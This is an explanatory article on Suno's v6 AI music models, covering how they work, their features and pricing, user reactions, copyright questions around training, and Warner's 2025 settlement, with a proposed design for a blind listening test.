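# Suno's v6 music models and their licences from Warner, BMG and Believe

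## Suno, AI-generated music and the rights in a song

Suno is an American company whose software turns a typed description into a finished song, with singing and instruments. On 9 September 2026 it released three new models, v6, v6-wild and v6-mini, and retired all its earlier ones. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), named three partners: Warner Music Group, one of the three largest record companies; BMG, the music company of the German group Bertelsmann; and Believe, a French distributor. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, Suno built v6 from scratch on licensed Warner music and data from its users, but used technical lessons and knowledge of users' preferences from the earlier models. The other two major record companies, Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment, have licensed nothing to Suno. They had been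 suing it since 2024 over the earlier models, which they say Suno trained on millions of their recordings without permission. On 18 September they sued again, arguing that v6 inherits the infringement.

### The company and its customers

Four colleagues from Kensho, a financial technology company that S&P Global bought in 2018, founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. According to *Suno*, a profile by Tianshi (2026) for the investment firm Contrary, Mikey Shulman is chief executive, Georg Kucsko is chief technology officer and Martin Camacho is president, while Keenan Freyberg was chief operating officer until January 2025. In *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview that predates v6, Shulman recalls that the founders originally meant to build software for making sense of audio, because they estimated that decent generated music was a couple of orders of magnitude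 out of reach. Then they found a way to compress sound far more efficiently than they had expected. Their early clips ran to 12.5 seconds and did not always contain the words the user had asked for. Suno offered the generator through the chat platform Discord in 2023 and opened a website that December. It released a new model every few months from v3 in April 2024 to v5.5 in March 2026.

Using Suno takes no musical skill. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026) describes Shulman and a colleague typing a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute), getting a usable rhythm and adjusting it with editing tools. Users can also write their own lyrics or upload audio. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that 90 percent of the people on Suno on any given day make something, and that most of them do it for fun and don't take the song elsewhere. One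 exception is the poet Telisha Jones, who used Suno to set her poems to music under the name Xania Monet, reached several Billboard charts in September 2025 and, Tianshi reports, signed a $3 million record deal.

Suno has a free plan and two paid ones, Pro and Premier. Only paying subscribers get v6 and v6-wild, and only they may use their songs commercially. Suno advertised the song allowances below in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide reported that the newer download limits would start on 3 September, six days before v6 came out. Until then, subscribers could download as much as they liked.

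| Plan | Price per month | Songs (April 2026) | Downloads (from 3 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 a day | 7 in total, ever |
| Pro | $10, or $8 on a yearly plan | up to 500 a month | 20 a month |
| Premier | $30, or $24 on a yearly plan | up to 2,000 a month | 60 a month |

Brody, Suno's product chief, says that subscribers own what they generate. But under the terms of service, Suno assigns subscribers whatever rights it has in a song and, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* pointed out, does not promise that any copyright exists. The US Copyright Office registers only what a human has authored, so a song generated from a one-line prompt may have no copyright owner.

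The best figures for the size of the business come from a LinkedIn post by Shulman on 25 February 2026, covered in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. He said that more than 100 million people had used Suno, 2 million were paying, and annual recurring revenue was $300 million. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of subscription income projected over a year, so Suno had not necessarily earned that much in any twelve months. The figures fit together, working out at $12.50 per subscriber per month, which suggests that most subscribers are on the cheaper plan. Axios was still using the February figures at the launch in September. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) put the output at 7 million songs a day, enough to match the whole Spotify catalogue in about two weeks.

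Investors have continued to back Suno despite the lawsuits. Shulman (2026), in *The Next Chapter for Suno*, announced on 3 June that the company had raised over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, in a round led by Bond Capital. Its valuation had been $2.45 billion in November 2025 and $500 million in May 2024. According to Tianshi, Suno spent $32 million on computing and $2,000 on data from its founding to January 2024, which helps explain the music industry's mood.

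### How a text-to-music model works

A model of this kind is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets these values using a collection of recordings, descriptions of each one (genre, mood, instruments) and the lyrics of any that have singing.

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno works with 48,000 of them a second. At that rate, a three-minute song has 8.64 million for each channel. Predicting them one at a time would be too slow, so developers first compress the audio with a codec. Its encoder turns short slices of sound into codes from a fixed list, and its decoder turns the codes back into sound. For example, the codec in Bark, a speech and audio model that Suno released as open source in April 2023, represents each second of audio as 600 codes (75 steps of eight) instead of 24,000 numbers.

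The main model then learns to continue a sequence. In the approach known as autoregression, its input is the description, the lyrics and the codes of a song up to some point, and its output is a probability for every code that could come next. The training program checks this against the code that really did come next, and shifts the adjustable values a little so that the right answer becomes more probable. If *c* stands for the description and lyrics, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the codes of one song, the model estimates

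*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = *p*(*x*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *c*) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, *c*)

and training pushes this product up for the songs in the collection. Over enough songs the values come to capture what tends to follow what: how a chorus answers a verse, how a country singer bends a note.

To generate a song, the same model runs without a correct answer to check against. It draws a code at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, and at the end the decoder turns the whole sequence into sound. Because each draw is random, one prompt can produce any number of different songs. At Suno, language models first write the lyrics if the user has not, and expand a phrase such as "90s hip hop" into fuller instructions. Suno then generates voice and instruments together as one sound. Shulman says Suno deliberately gave the models no knowledge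 of notes or instruments because it believed a model built around the twelve tones of Western music could never produce a thirteenth.

The main alternative to autoregression is diffusion, in which a model starts from noise and cleans up the whole clip over many passes. Shulman says Suno chose autoregression because it could produce full songs, and accepted duller sound than its competitors had.

Suno then trains the models further on users' preferences. It generates two versions of each song and records which one the user favours. Shulman credits research and this preference data for most of the improvement between models, and says that size matters much less than it does for language models. Until v6 came out, the public could only choose between songs from the earlier models, so the preference data is one link between the new models and the old.

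This outline covers the earlier models and comes from an executive speaking to a venture capital peer of Suno's backers. Suno has not published the architecture of its music models. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* reports that Brody declined to explain how v6 works, beyond saying that Suno had trained it on a new set of data.

Copyright matters at two stages of the process. Before training, the company has to copy whole recordings onto its own machines. After training, an output might resemble an existing song closely enough to count as a copy of it. The law treats these two stages differently, and it also distinguishes between the two copyrights in a song.

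### The recording and the composition

A song's composition, meaning its melody and words, and each recording of it are separate works with their own copyrights. For example, Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released it in 1974, and Whitney Houston released her version in 1992. The composition belongs to Parton's side, through her publishing company, Velvet Apple Music. Houston's recording has a different owner. Arista Records, which is now part of Sony, released it. Parton's 1974 recording of the same composition has its own copyright.

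A company that copies the Houston track into a training collection copies both the recording and the composition. Unless an exception such as fair use applies, it needs permission from Sony for the recording and from Parton's publishing company for the composition, and neither can give permission on the other's behalf. Houston's estate may be due royalties under her contract, but it does not own the recording. Copyright does not cover her name or voice, but state laws on the commercial use of a person's identity protect them. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three others filed a claim against Suno based on this sort of right on 1 September 2026.

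Ownership of most recent hits is more complicated than this. A song with five writers can have five publishers, each licensing its own share. A recording that Warner owns may well contain a composition that belongs partly to Universal's publishing arm. So when a company describes a model as licensed, readers still need to know which of the two rights it means, and for what share of each song.

### Who owns and who collects

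Record labels own or control recordings. The three largest (Universal, Sony and Warner) are called the majors. The rest are independent labels, many of which license their music jointly through an agency called Merlin. Publishers do the equivalent job for compositions by signing songwriters, licensing the songs and collecting the money. Round Hill Music, which sued Suno in August 2026, is a publisher. Each major also owns a publisher, and BMG is both a publisher and a label.

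A distributor delivers recordings to Spotify and other services for artists and small labels, who generally keep their copyrights. Believe works largely in this way, and its TuneCore service is open to musicians without a label. A distributor that does not own the music usually cannot license it for training without the owner's permission. This would explain Believe's promise, reported in Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), to pay "artists who consent to participate". Warner has a stronger copyright position with the recordings it owns, though its contracts with artists may set further terms.

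Collecting societies act for thousands of songwriters and publishers, selling licences in bulk and dividing up the proceeds. GEMA in Germany, Koda in Denmark and SOCAN in Canada have sued Suno, and GEMA won its case in Munich on 31 July 2026. The rights a society can license vary by country. GEMA licenses copying as well as public performance, but ASCAP, one of the main American societies, licenses only public performance, so it could not authorise copying songs to train a model.

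### Fair use

American law permits some copying without anyone's permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives courts four factors to weigh, and no single one settles the matter:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask whether the copier is doing something new with the work or merely substituting for it.
2. The nature of the work. Creative works such as songs get more protection than factual ones.
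3. How much the copier took, in quantity and importance. Training normally takes the whole track.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Suno relies on the first fair use factor. In its September 2026 filing, quoted by Complete Music Update, it described training as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public" and said the end result is a new product that does not infringe. Universal and Sony deny that this kind of training is fair use.

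The fourth factor is probably the harder one for Suno. Its licences with Warner, BMG and Believe suggest that a market for training rights exists and that Suno went years without paying for them. This may count for less than it seems to, because in 2025 two federal judges in California, ruling in cases about books, refused to treat lost training fees as the relevant harm. One of them, Vince Chhabria, thought that a flood of machine-made works competing with the originals could matter a great deal. Seven million songs a day could be substantial competition if people other than their makers listen to them. Shulman's remark that most users take their songs nowhere else helps Suno on this point, but Xania Monet's chart positions count against it.

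### Imitation and section 114(b)

A rule specific to recordings also affects the American cases. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 114(b)), the owner of a recording can stop others from duplicating, remixing or rearranging the actual sounds in it. The right does not cover a new recording made entirely of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A singer who copied Houston's performance exactly would not need a licence from Sony for the recording, but she would still need one for the composition, because that copyright covers the melody and words whoever sings them.

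This rule gives music generators considerable protection. If an output consists of newly synthesised sound, its resemblance to a famous singer or band does not by itself infringe the recording. But Congress had human imitators in mind in the 1970s, and a record company might argue that a model which reproduces a passage almost exactly, after training on that very recording, has recaptured its sounds "indirectly", which the statute also covers. A label that relies on resemblance alone still has a weak claim, but the rule does not limit the claim of a publisher who can show that an output repeats a protected melody or lyric.

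Section 114(b) does not excuse the copies used for training. A file on Suno's servers that holds Houston's track contains the actual sounds, so Suno needs either a licence or fair use for that copy, however original the songs its models generate.

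## The three v6 models and what they can do

Until September 2026, Suno's model menu was mostly a list of successive versions. Contrary Research counted six models in May. With v6, Suno replaced them with three models of the same generation, each meant for a different use. All three can generate up to eight minutes of music at a time, according to Suno's help page *What's new in v6?*

v6 is the main model. Suno describes it as reliable and precise, and recommends it to people who already know what they want. v6-wild is less predictable. Shulman suggests using it to find ideas and then bringing the good ones back into v6 for refinement. v6-mini is lighter and faster. It is the only one of the three that free users get, but subscribers can use it too, for trying out ideas quickly. It saves them time rather than money, since a song appears to cost the same five credits on v6-mini as on v6. The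 tip in Suno's *Current Models* is to start with v6 for the most control and switch to v6-wild for a surprise.

### Predictable and varied output

The difference between v6 and v6-wild comes from preference data. Training a model on users' choices makes it produce more of the popular kinds of song, which improves the average song but also makes the songs more alike. According to Roo Knows, a newsletter whose author sells packs of Suno prompts, Brody described this as overfitting to what people enjoy on average, which pulls the songs towards pop. The newsletter reports that Suno tuned v6-wild less closely to average taste.

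Suno has not published its tuning method, but a standard one from language models shows how strong the pull can be. Let *p*(*x* | *c*) be the probability of song *x* given prompt *c* before tuning. The tuned model then aims for probabilities proportional to

*p*(*x* | *c*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *c*) / *β*)

where *r* is a score for how much users like the song, estimated from their choices, and *β* controls how far tuning may move the model. The smaller *β* is, the more the scores dominate. Suppose two songs were equally probable before tuning, and 60 percent of users prefer the first. With *β* at 1, the tuned model produces them in a ratio of 60 to 40. With *β* at 0.1, the ratio is about 98 to 2. Four users in ten liked the second song better, and hardly anyone will hear it.

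Musicians may well want the second song. Brody told Engadget that they often want a "brainstorming partner" more than the single best output. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes them with his producers. A bad take does little harm in that kind of work. Someone who needs a finished song quickly, such as for a birthday that day, is probably better off with v6.

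v6-wild also keeps less strictly to instructions. Suno's help page describes its results as going further from the prompt and mixing genres, so a user who asks for a fiddle and gets a synthesiser has not necessarily found a fault.

### Editing and combining songs

Most of the new functions replace one or more separate tools with a single written request. The example requests below come from Shulman's launch post and Suno's *v6 FAQ*.

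**Changing a section.** A user can ask for a gospel choir to sing the chorus, and Suno says the rest of the song stays the same. Suno's Song Editor could already remake one section, but users worked on it through the waveform, a graph of the sound. Suno has not explained how v6 keeps the rest unchanged. A model that works in codes could keep the codes for the verses and generate new ones only for the chorus, taking into account what comes before and after. The joins would be difficult where a held note or a cymbal runs from one section into the next.

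Users can also change a single word in a lyric. Suno's example replaces "love" with "light" and leaves everything else intact. This is fairly easy because both words have one syllable. A word with more syllables would need extra notes or faster singing.

**Mashups.** A user can ask v6 for the vocals from one song and the drums from another, with new lyrics about losing control, in the style of 1980s synthwave. An older Mashup tool combined two songs, whereas v6 accepts several sources and a description of what to take from each. Suno presents this as a way to combine the user's own songs. Brody told Axios that Suno still blocks prompts that directly ask for a song resembling a known artist or an existing song. Shulman says that Suno screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use.

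**Sampling and isolating.** Sampling means taking a piece of one recording and building it into another. Suno's example request is to sample the riff at 0:45, isolate the guitar and build a beat around it. Suno already had separate tools for sampling and for splitting a song into stems (individual tracks for the voice, drums and so on). With v6, the user can ask for all of this in one request.

**Mixed prompts.** One prompt can combine text, audio, images and video, and refer to Suno songs and playlists. For example, a user could submit a photograph, a hummed voice memo and a diary page. The memo can supply a tune, but the photograph can only suggest a mood or subject. Suno has not said how it turns pictures into musical instructions. Users can also simply describe a feeling, such as that of being on a rooftop at midnight.

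According to the independent *Suno Guide* (2026), updated on 2 December, free users can extend or cover a song, but only subscribers can crop it or replace a section.

### Simple mode, Variety and Max Mode

Simple mode is a single text box. Before v6, users typed a description into it and got two versions of a song. Now they can attach material, give several instructions at once and let Suno choose the tool, such as Extend, which continues a song, or Cover, which remakes it in another style.

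Custom mode has separate fields for style and lyrics, and sliders for how strange the song should be and how closely it should follow the style description. Digimuziek's *Suno v6* (2026), a post on a Dutch music blog, gives the limits as 1,000 characters for style and 5,000 for lyrics, the same as in v5.5. Users can put directions in square brackets among the lyrics, for example to ask for a whispered bridge. Digimuziek reports that v6 follows these directions more than v5 did. But Suno has published no guidance on them for v6, and the *Suno Guide* recommends testing each one before building a song around it. Digimuziek also advises putting exclusions in their separate field, because writing "no male voice" in the style field can produce a male voice.

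According to Suno, the Variety slider varies the results by rewriting the user's style prompt, and setting it to 0 leaves the prompt unchanged. Even at 0, the two versions of a song will differ because the model still draws its codes at random. Digimuziek found that two takes from one prompt can differ more than takes before and after a deliberate change of wording, and suggests keeping Variety low when testing a prompt. Because the random draws remain, a careful user would also compare several pairs of takes before crediting the new wording.

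Max Mode is an option that uses more credits per generation. Suno recommends it for songs longer than two minutes, for covers that should stay close to the original, for transferring one song's style to another, and for keeping the voice and style consistent throughout. Suno has not explained what Max Mode does differently. It might generate several candidates and keep the best, or run a larger model. Suno also doesn't say how many credits it uses. Roo Knows reports that it uses double the usual number, which would be 20 credits for two versions, but treats the figure as unconfirmed.

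### What a song costs

A normal generation uses 10 credits and produces two versions, as it did with v5.5. Prompts with many images or videos use more. Suno's *What type of plan do I have?* also lists the credit allowances for the first three plans below. The *Suno Guide* adds a fourth plan, Platinum, which is new since August and costs $120 a month, or $100 a month on a yearly plan.

| Plan | Song credits | Generations of two versions | Models |
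|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 50 a day | 5 a day | v6-mini |
| Pro | 2,500 a month | 250 a month | all three |
| Premier | 10,000 a month | 1,000 a month | all three |
| Platinum | 15,000 a month | 1,500 a month | all three |

On monthly billing, a credit costs 0.4 cents on Pro, 0.3 on Premier and 0.8 on Platinum, so Platinum is poor value for anyone who only wants to generate songs. The extra money pays for a larger download allowance and 20,000 credits a month for making images and video. Unused monthly credits expire. Subscribers who run out get 50 credits a day until their next monthly allowance.

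As an example, take a Pro subscriber who wants a country song about a lighthouse keeper.

1. She selects v6-wild in Simple mode and types "slow country song about a lighthouse keeper's last night, female voice, pedal steel". Suno writes the lyrics and returns two versions, for 10 credits. She likes neither and tries again, for another 10.
2. One of the new versions has a good tune but a mumbling singer. She switches to v6 and asks for a cover of it with a clearer voice (10 credits).
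3. She asks for a gospel choir in the last chorus and keeps the better of the two results (10 credits).
4. One line has the keeper looking at the "harbour". She wants "water", which has the same number of syllables, and asks for that one change (10 credits).
5. The singer's voice drifts a little between the verses, so she makes a close cover of the whole song in Max Mode (20 credits, if Roo Knows is right).

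The total is 70 credits, or 28 cents' worth of her subscription. This assumes that an edit uses as many credits as a new song, since Suno's help pages give no separate price for edits. The *Suno Guide* describes typically using 50 to 100 credits on a polished track with v5.5 and earlier models, so this example is in the usual range. She could make 35 songs a month this way, so she would reach her limit of 20 downloads before she ran out of credits. If she then wanted the song as separate stems, Suno's standard split would take another 50 credits.

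### The earlier models and the songs made with them

Digimuziek noted that the earlier models disappeared from the model menu on launch day. Existing songs stayed in users' libraries unchanged, and users can still play, share, remaster or cover them. But anything new they generate from an old song comes from v6, so a user who had finished half a song with v5.5 has to complete it with a v6 model and may hear the difference.

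A custom model is a version of Suno's model that a subscriber has fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on at least six of their own tracks. Each subscriber can have up to three. According to the newsletter Roo Knows, making one costs 100 credits and takes two to five minutes. At launch, the newsletter could not establish whether custom models still ran on v5.5, but Suno's FAQ now says that Suno automatically upgraded them all to v6.

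Fine-tuning slightly changes a particular model's adjustable values. Suno trained v6 from scratch, so changes made to v5.5 would not work in v6. Presumably Suno fine-tuned v6 on the same tracks. If so, subscribers kept their custom models' names and training material, but the models are new and may not sound the same. Songs already made with the old custom models remain available.

Prompts have the same problem, because users worked out their favourite wordings by trial and error on models that no longer exist. Suno offers a video tutorial for people who want the old sound back, which starts them on v6-wild and the Variety slider. The *Suno Guide* points out that, according to the tutorial's description, it isn't meant to make v6 behave exactly like an older model.

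### How good the models are

Suno calls the v6 models its best yet, saying they are faster, more expressive and higher in quality. It also claims that v6-mini gives better and faster results than any other company's free model. Brody told Engadget that users can listen to a track within seconds of writing a prompt. When Music Business Worldwide asked him how v6 could be an improvement without Universal's and Sony's recordings, he credited the models' design and their tuning on preferences more than the training data. Neither the launch post nor the help pages give measurements for any of these claims.

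Suno could easily have tested v6 against v5.5, since its preference data comes from comparisons of this kind. Outsiders can no longer run new prompts through both models because v5.5 is gone, so they can only compare v6 with songs that people saved before September.

Early press coverage mainly covers features. In *Suno v6*, an article for the music-equipment site Gearnews, Schmahl calls sampling the standout addition and concludes that v6 gives producers much more creative control, but reports no listening test. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* repeats Suno's descriptions without rating the sound. Digimuziek is more useful on how the models behave. It finds that v6 responds better to musical language, but that vague prompts now give worse results and users can't simply reuse their old prompts.

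Roo Knows also relays notes from a Japanese reviewer who tried the models on launch day. The reviewer could not clearly tell v6 from v5.5, thought v6-mini was surprisingly strong for a free model, and found about half of the v6-wild songs broken and unusable. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person's sample and is reported second-hand by someone who sells prompts. The v6-wild result is what one would expect from a model with less preference tuning, though. The *Suno Guide*, whose author generated thousands of tracks with the earlier models, includes no test results for v6.

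### Changes up to December 2026

By early December Suno had announced no successor to v6. Suno's *What's New* mostly lists features added around the models. Speech, released in testing on 1 October, generates a spoken performance and its soundtrack together. Premier subscribers can now share custom models with collaborators and train them on twice as much material. A connection to assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, also in testing, lets people make songs within a chat. On 17 November Suno added Visuals, which makes album art, lyric videos and clips of up to 15 seconds.

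Suno has also kept improving Studio, its browser-based editing program for Premier subscribers. Version 2.0 came out in August with audio effects and support for MIDI, a format that stores notes rather than sound. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), dated 8 October, covers better detection of the first beat in a bar, a quick way to stretch a clip to fit the tempo, and curved fades. This kind of tool is still useful alongside plain-language editing. According to Roo Knows, Brody conceded that an exact cut is painful to describe in words but takes a second to make by dragging the waveform.

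The models may have changed without a new version number. At launch, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music, and Axios reported that music from participating Believe artists was also being added. Suno has not said whether this changed how v6 sounds.

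## Users' objections to v6 and to the loss of the earlier models

Some users disliked v6 or wanted an earlier model back, but there is little evidence of how many. The dated, sourced reactions from September 2026 are a short thread on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new software, and a handful of blog posts, newsletters and press articles. None of them mentions a petition, a poll or an average user rating. The Gearnews article on v6 shows a score of 2.2 out of 5, but this appears to be readers' rating of the article itself, since it sits beside the reading time. Suno has more than 2 million paying users, so a few posts are weak evidence of what the typical user thinks.

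### What users objected to

The best-documented problem, which Digimuziek raised on 14 September, is that old prompts no longer work as they did. The post draws partly on a guide from HookGenius, a prompt tool, so it isn't based purely on one user's experience. It also suggests that some bad results come from settings. For songs that sound too generic, the first setting to check is the Style Influence slider, which starts at 50 percent.

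Other users objected to losing the choice of model. According to Contrary Research, paying subscribers in May 2026 could still pick any version from v3.5, which dated from mid-2024, to v5.5, so anyone who disliked a new model could go back to an earlier one. Free users lost their version of v4.5. One commenter in the Product Hunt thread suggested this was because models trained before the licensing deals were "the awkward ones to keep serving". That explanation is plausible, since Suno had promised Warner in 2025 that it would retire those models.

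None of the September reactions describes an actual problem with a converted custom model or an unfinished project, though both are plausible grievances. For example, a subscriber who had made eight songs of a ten-song album with a custom model on v5.5 would have to make the last two with v6. If those two didn't match the rest, she could cover the first eight in v6 as well, but she might like the new versions less.

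There is little on v6's sound quality beyond the Japanese reviewer's launch-day notes. Complaints about v5.5 are more detailed. Jack Righteous' *Suno v5.5 Review for Creators* describes a split reaction to that model, with some users reporting hiss, distortion and flat vocals. Zinstrel's *What If We're Wrong About Suno?*, a newsletter article from August 2026, says that users on Discord and Reddit heavily criticised v5.5 as a step backward. Zinstrel is openly pessimistic about Suno, so the article may give critics too much space. Both accounts predate v6, so they aren't evidence against it, but they suggest that v5.5 was less popular while it was available than the reaction to its loss might imply.

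### Fears from before the launch

Many users expected licensed models to be worse long before they heard one. *Democratization vs. Copyright*, a blog post by a former member of the AI music company Mubert, examined reactions to Suno's November 2025 deal with Warner. It classed 71 percent of 383 Reddit comments, written by 229 people in eight threads, as negative or concerned. The most common fear was that a model trained on a smaller, licensed collection would be less creative, which came up 115 times. The sample from X was only 48 posts, some of them by industry professionals, and 48 percent of the users' posts in it were negative.

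These are the most precise figures on users' feelings about licensed models, but they cover reactions to a deal, not to v6. They also depend on one person's reading of eight threads. Commenters averaged 1.7 comments each, so some were counted more than once. The fear was reasonable, because a model can't easily learn styles missing from its training data. But anyone who had it in 2025 would have been listening for faults in September 2026 and could easily have blamed the licences for an ordinary bad output.

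Users also complained about downloads in the 2025 comments. Suno's new download limits began at almost the same time as v6, so a subscriber who cancelled in mid-September might have been objecting to the limits, the new models or both. WBUR (2026) reported an exodus of frustrated users from Suno's rival Udio after its deal with Universal blocked them from downloading their own songs. There is no comparable report of users leaving Suno over v6.

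Some Reddit and X users asked Alibaba's Qwen team to release an open music model instead. People could keep running such a model on their own computers after its developer retired it, whereas Suno's models run only on Suno's servers.

### Favourable reactions

The Product Hunt thread is mostly positive. One commenter called the editing functions the useful change in v6. Another had loved Suno since its first version and planned to try the new models, but gave no opinion of them. In a longer review on the same site, one user praises Suno as a source of unexpected melodies and genre blends to rebuild with real instruments, but doesn't say which model they used. Product Hunt attracts people who like trying new software, and some of these commenters have their own products listed there, so a friendly reception was likely.

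Press coverage was also positive, including Schmahl's article for Gearnews. Despite its warning about old prompts, Digimuziek was pleased with how closely v6 follows instructions, which users can also write in Dutch. These findings are compatible, because a model that follows instructions more closely will also follow the accidental ones in an old prompt.

### Suno's response

By 10 September, the day after the launch, Suno's FAQ addressed what to do "if I preferred working with older Suno models", which suggests that Suno had expected the objection. Suno answers that it designed the v6 family to support every way in which people liked working with past models, and links to the tutorial on recreating their results. This advice doesn't help someone who needs an exact match for a half-finished song.

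Suno's list of product changes up to 23 November doesn't include the return of any earlier model, and complaints were unlikely to bring one back, given Suno's promise to Warner. Premier subscribers received a larger training allowance for custom models, which might help some subscribers get closer to their old sound. Suno presented the increase as one of several collaboration features and didn't connect it with complaints about v6.

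In the same list, Suno responds to criticism of a different product, Studio 2.0. It says many users told it that the clip settings were hard to find and read, and that it moved them to a larger panel. It acknowledges no similar complaints about the sound of v6. Suno may have received fewer of them or preferred not to publicise them.

### Why complaints are a poor measure of quality

People choose whether to post about a new model, and disappointed people have more reason to. If one in every thousand paying subscribers had complained about v6, that would have made 2,000 complaints, enough to dominate a forum for weeks. The rest weren't necessarily happy, though, since some unhappy subscribers cancel without complaining.

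The comparison users make is also unfair to v6. Someone who remembers how good v5.5 was is probably comparing a few favourites, selected from many takes, with the first takes from v6. Suppose the two models are equally good, and a user's favourite from v5.5 was the best of 20 takes. The user then runs the same prompt once in v6 and gets two more. Each of the 22 takes is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that a v6 take is the best is 2 in 22, or about 9 percent, and ten out of eleven users would conclude that v6 was worse.

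v5.5 also has an advantage over v6 because users had months to learn what worked with it. That advantage should shrink as they get used to v6, so complaints from the first week are the least informative.

The complaints could still be right. Preference tuning favours average taste, so v6 could be worse for users with unusual taste even if most people prefer it.

### A blind listening test

The way to find out is to have people compare songs without knowing which model made them. Suno could do this most easily, provided it has kept a working copy of v5.5. It has also recruited judges before: a feature called Listen & Rank gave users free credits for rating other people's clips. But Suno has an interest in the result, so outsiders should choose the prompts and publish the findings. A fair test could work like this:

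1. The organisers publish the question, the number of comparisons and the method of analysis before anyone hears a song.
2. They draw 200 prompts at random from those that users have written, each with finished lyrics so that both models sing the same words.
3. Each model makes one song per prompt, with any setting that rewrites the prompt turned off. Nobody replaces a bad take.
4. The organisers make the songs equally loud, because people tend to prefer the louder of two recordings. They also remove any labels that identify the model.
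5. Each of 200 listeners hears one pair in random order and has to pick a favourite.
6. The listeners then guess which song came from the newer model. If they are right much more than half the time, the test wasn't properly blind.

With a new prompt and a new listener each time, the 200 comparisons are independent. If *p* is the share that v6 wins and *n* the number of comparisons, the standard error is

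√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 200 comparisons split evenly, the standard error is √(0.25 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, 6.9 points. If v6 won 54 percent of the comparisons, its true share could plausibly be between 47 and 61 percent. That result would not establish a winner, but a 62 percent win clearly would.

The last two columns of the table give the chance that tests of different sizes would detect a real preference of 55 or 60 percent for one model, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

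| Comparisons | Standard error | Margin of error (95%) | Chance of detecting 55% | Chance of detecting 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 13.9 points | 8% | 24% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 26% | 79% |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 81% | over 99% |

200 comparisons are enough to detect a large difference, but probably not a small one. A small difference is quite possible. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* discusses a preprint study in which most listeners could not tell AI music from human music, and two successive models from the same company may be even harder to tell apart. If the budget allows, 800 comparisons would be much safer.

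Using fewer listeners for the same number of comparisons would save money but reduce precision, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If 20 listeners each judged ten pairs, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between any two choices by the same person, the 200 comparisons would be only as precise as about 105 independent ones, and the margin of error would rise to 9.6 points.

Prompts written for v5.5 favour that model, so a test that reused them would measure how well users' old prompting habits carry over to v6. To measure what the models can do, the organisers could give experienced users the same brief, time and credits on each model and ask them to make the best song they can. v6 might well do better in this second test even if it lost the first.

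Even then, an overall win could hide losses in particular genres. If the 200 pairs covered ten genres equally, each genre would have 20 comparisons and a margin of error of about 22 points. The organisers would need a few hundred metal comparisons to find out whether v6 is worse at metal.

To compare the models without Suno's help, outsiders would have to use songs that people saved before September. They could pick old songs at random from volunteers' libraries, run the same prompts through v6 and play both versions to strangers. The test would favour v5.5, because people delete bad takes and because they wrote the prompts for the old model. A win for v5.5 could therefore reflect those advantages, but a win for v6 would be good evidence that the new model is at least as good.

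## Warner's 2025 settlement, and why Universal and Sony did not follow

In a settlement with Warner announced on 25 November 2025, Suno agreed to retire its existing models, so it could not easily have kept v5.5 for the users who preferred it. Universal and Sony, which sued Suno together with Warner in 2024, have made no deals with it. The public argument is mostly about whether people should be able to take songs off the service that generated them. Money is probably also a factor, though the companies say much less about it.

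### The terms of the agreement

Most of what outsiders know about the settlement comes from the press release by Warner Music Group (2025). Warner dropped its claims against Suno, ending its part in the 2024 lawsuit over the earlier models. Warner did not say whether Suno paid for past use of its recordings. Universal had been more open a month earlier, when it described its settlement with Suno's competitor Udio as "compensatory".

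Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and to retire its existing ones when it did. The release gave no specific date, and progress looked slow from outside. In March, 114 days after the announcement, Music Business Worldwide's founder, Tim Ingham, was asking where the licensed model was, according to the site's article *Suno’s licensing talks with major labels in limbo with ‘no path forward’*. In April the Financial Times reported that the partnership had made minimal progress. Suno released v6 on 9 September, 288 days after the announcement, and retired the earlier models the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, attributes their retirement to the settlement.

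The companies also agreed to restrict downloads. Free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them. Paying users would get a monthly allowance and could buy more. On the day of the announcement, Shulman (2025) assured users in *A new chapter in music creation* that downloads were not going away and that Suno Studio would keep unlimited downloads. Warner's release doesn't mention this exemption.

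Artists and songwriters got an opt-in, which Warner said would give them full control over whether and how new AI songs use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list does not include recordings. A Warner singer can apparently keep her voice out of the artist-based products Suno is planning, but nothing in the announcement lets her stop Warner from supplying her recordings for training, although her contract with Warner might. In September, Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Warner had worked out which music to supply.

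The position of songwriters is less clear. A promise about compositions in "new AI-generated music" could cover training, or only songs that recognisably reuse an existing tune or lyric. Shulman's post supports the narrow reading, because it describes the opt-in as a way for users to build songs around participating artists. It is also unclear how much of Warner's publishing business, Warner Chappell, which has more than a million copyrights, the agreement covers. Warner and Udio said their settlement that same month covered both recordings and publishing, as Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reported, but the Suno announcement has no equivalent statement.

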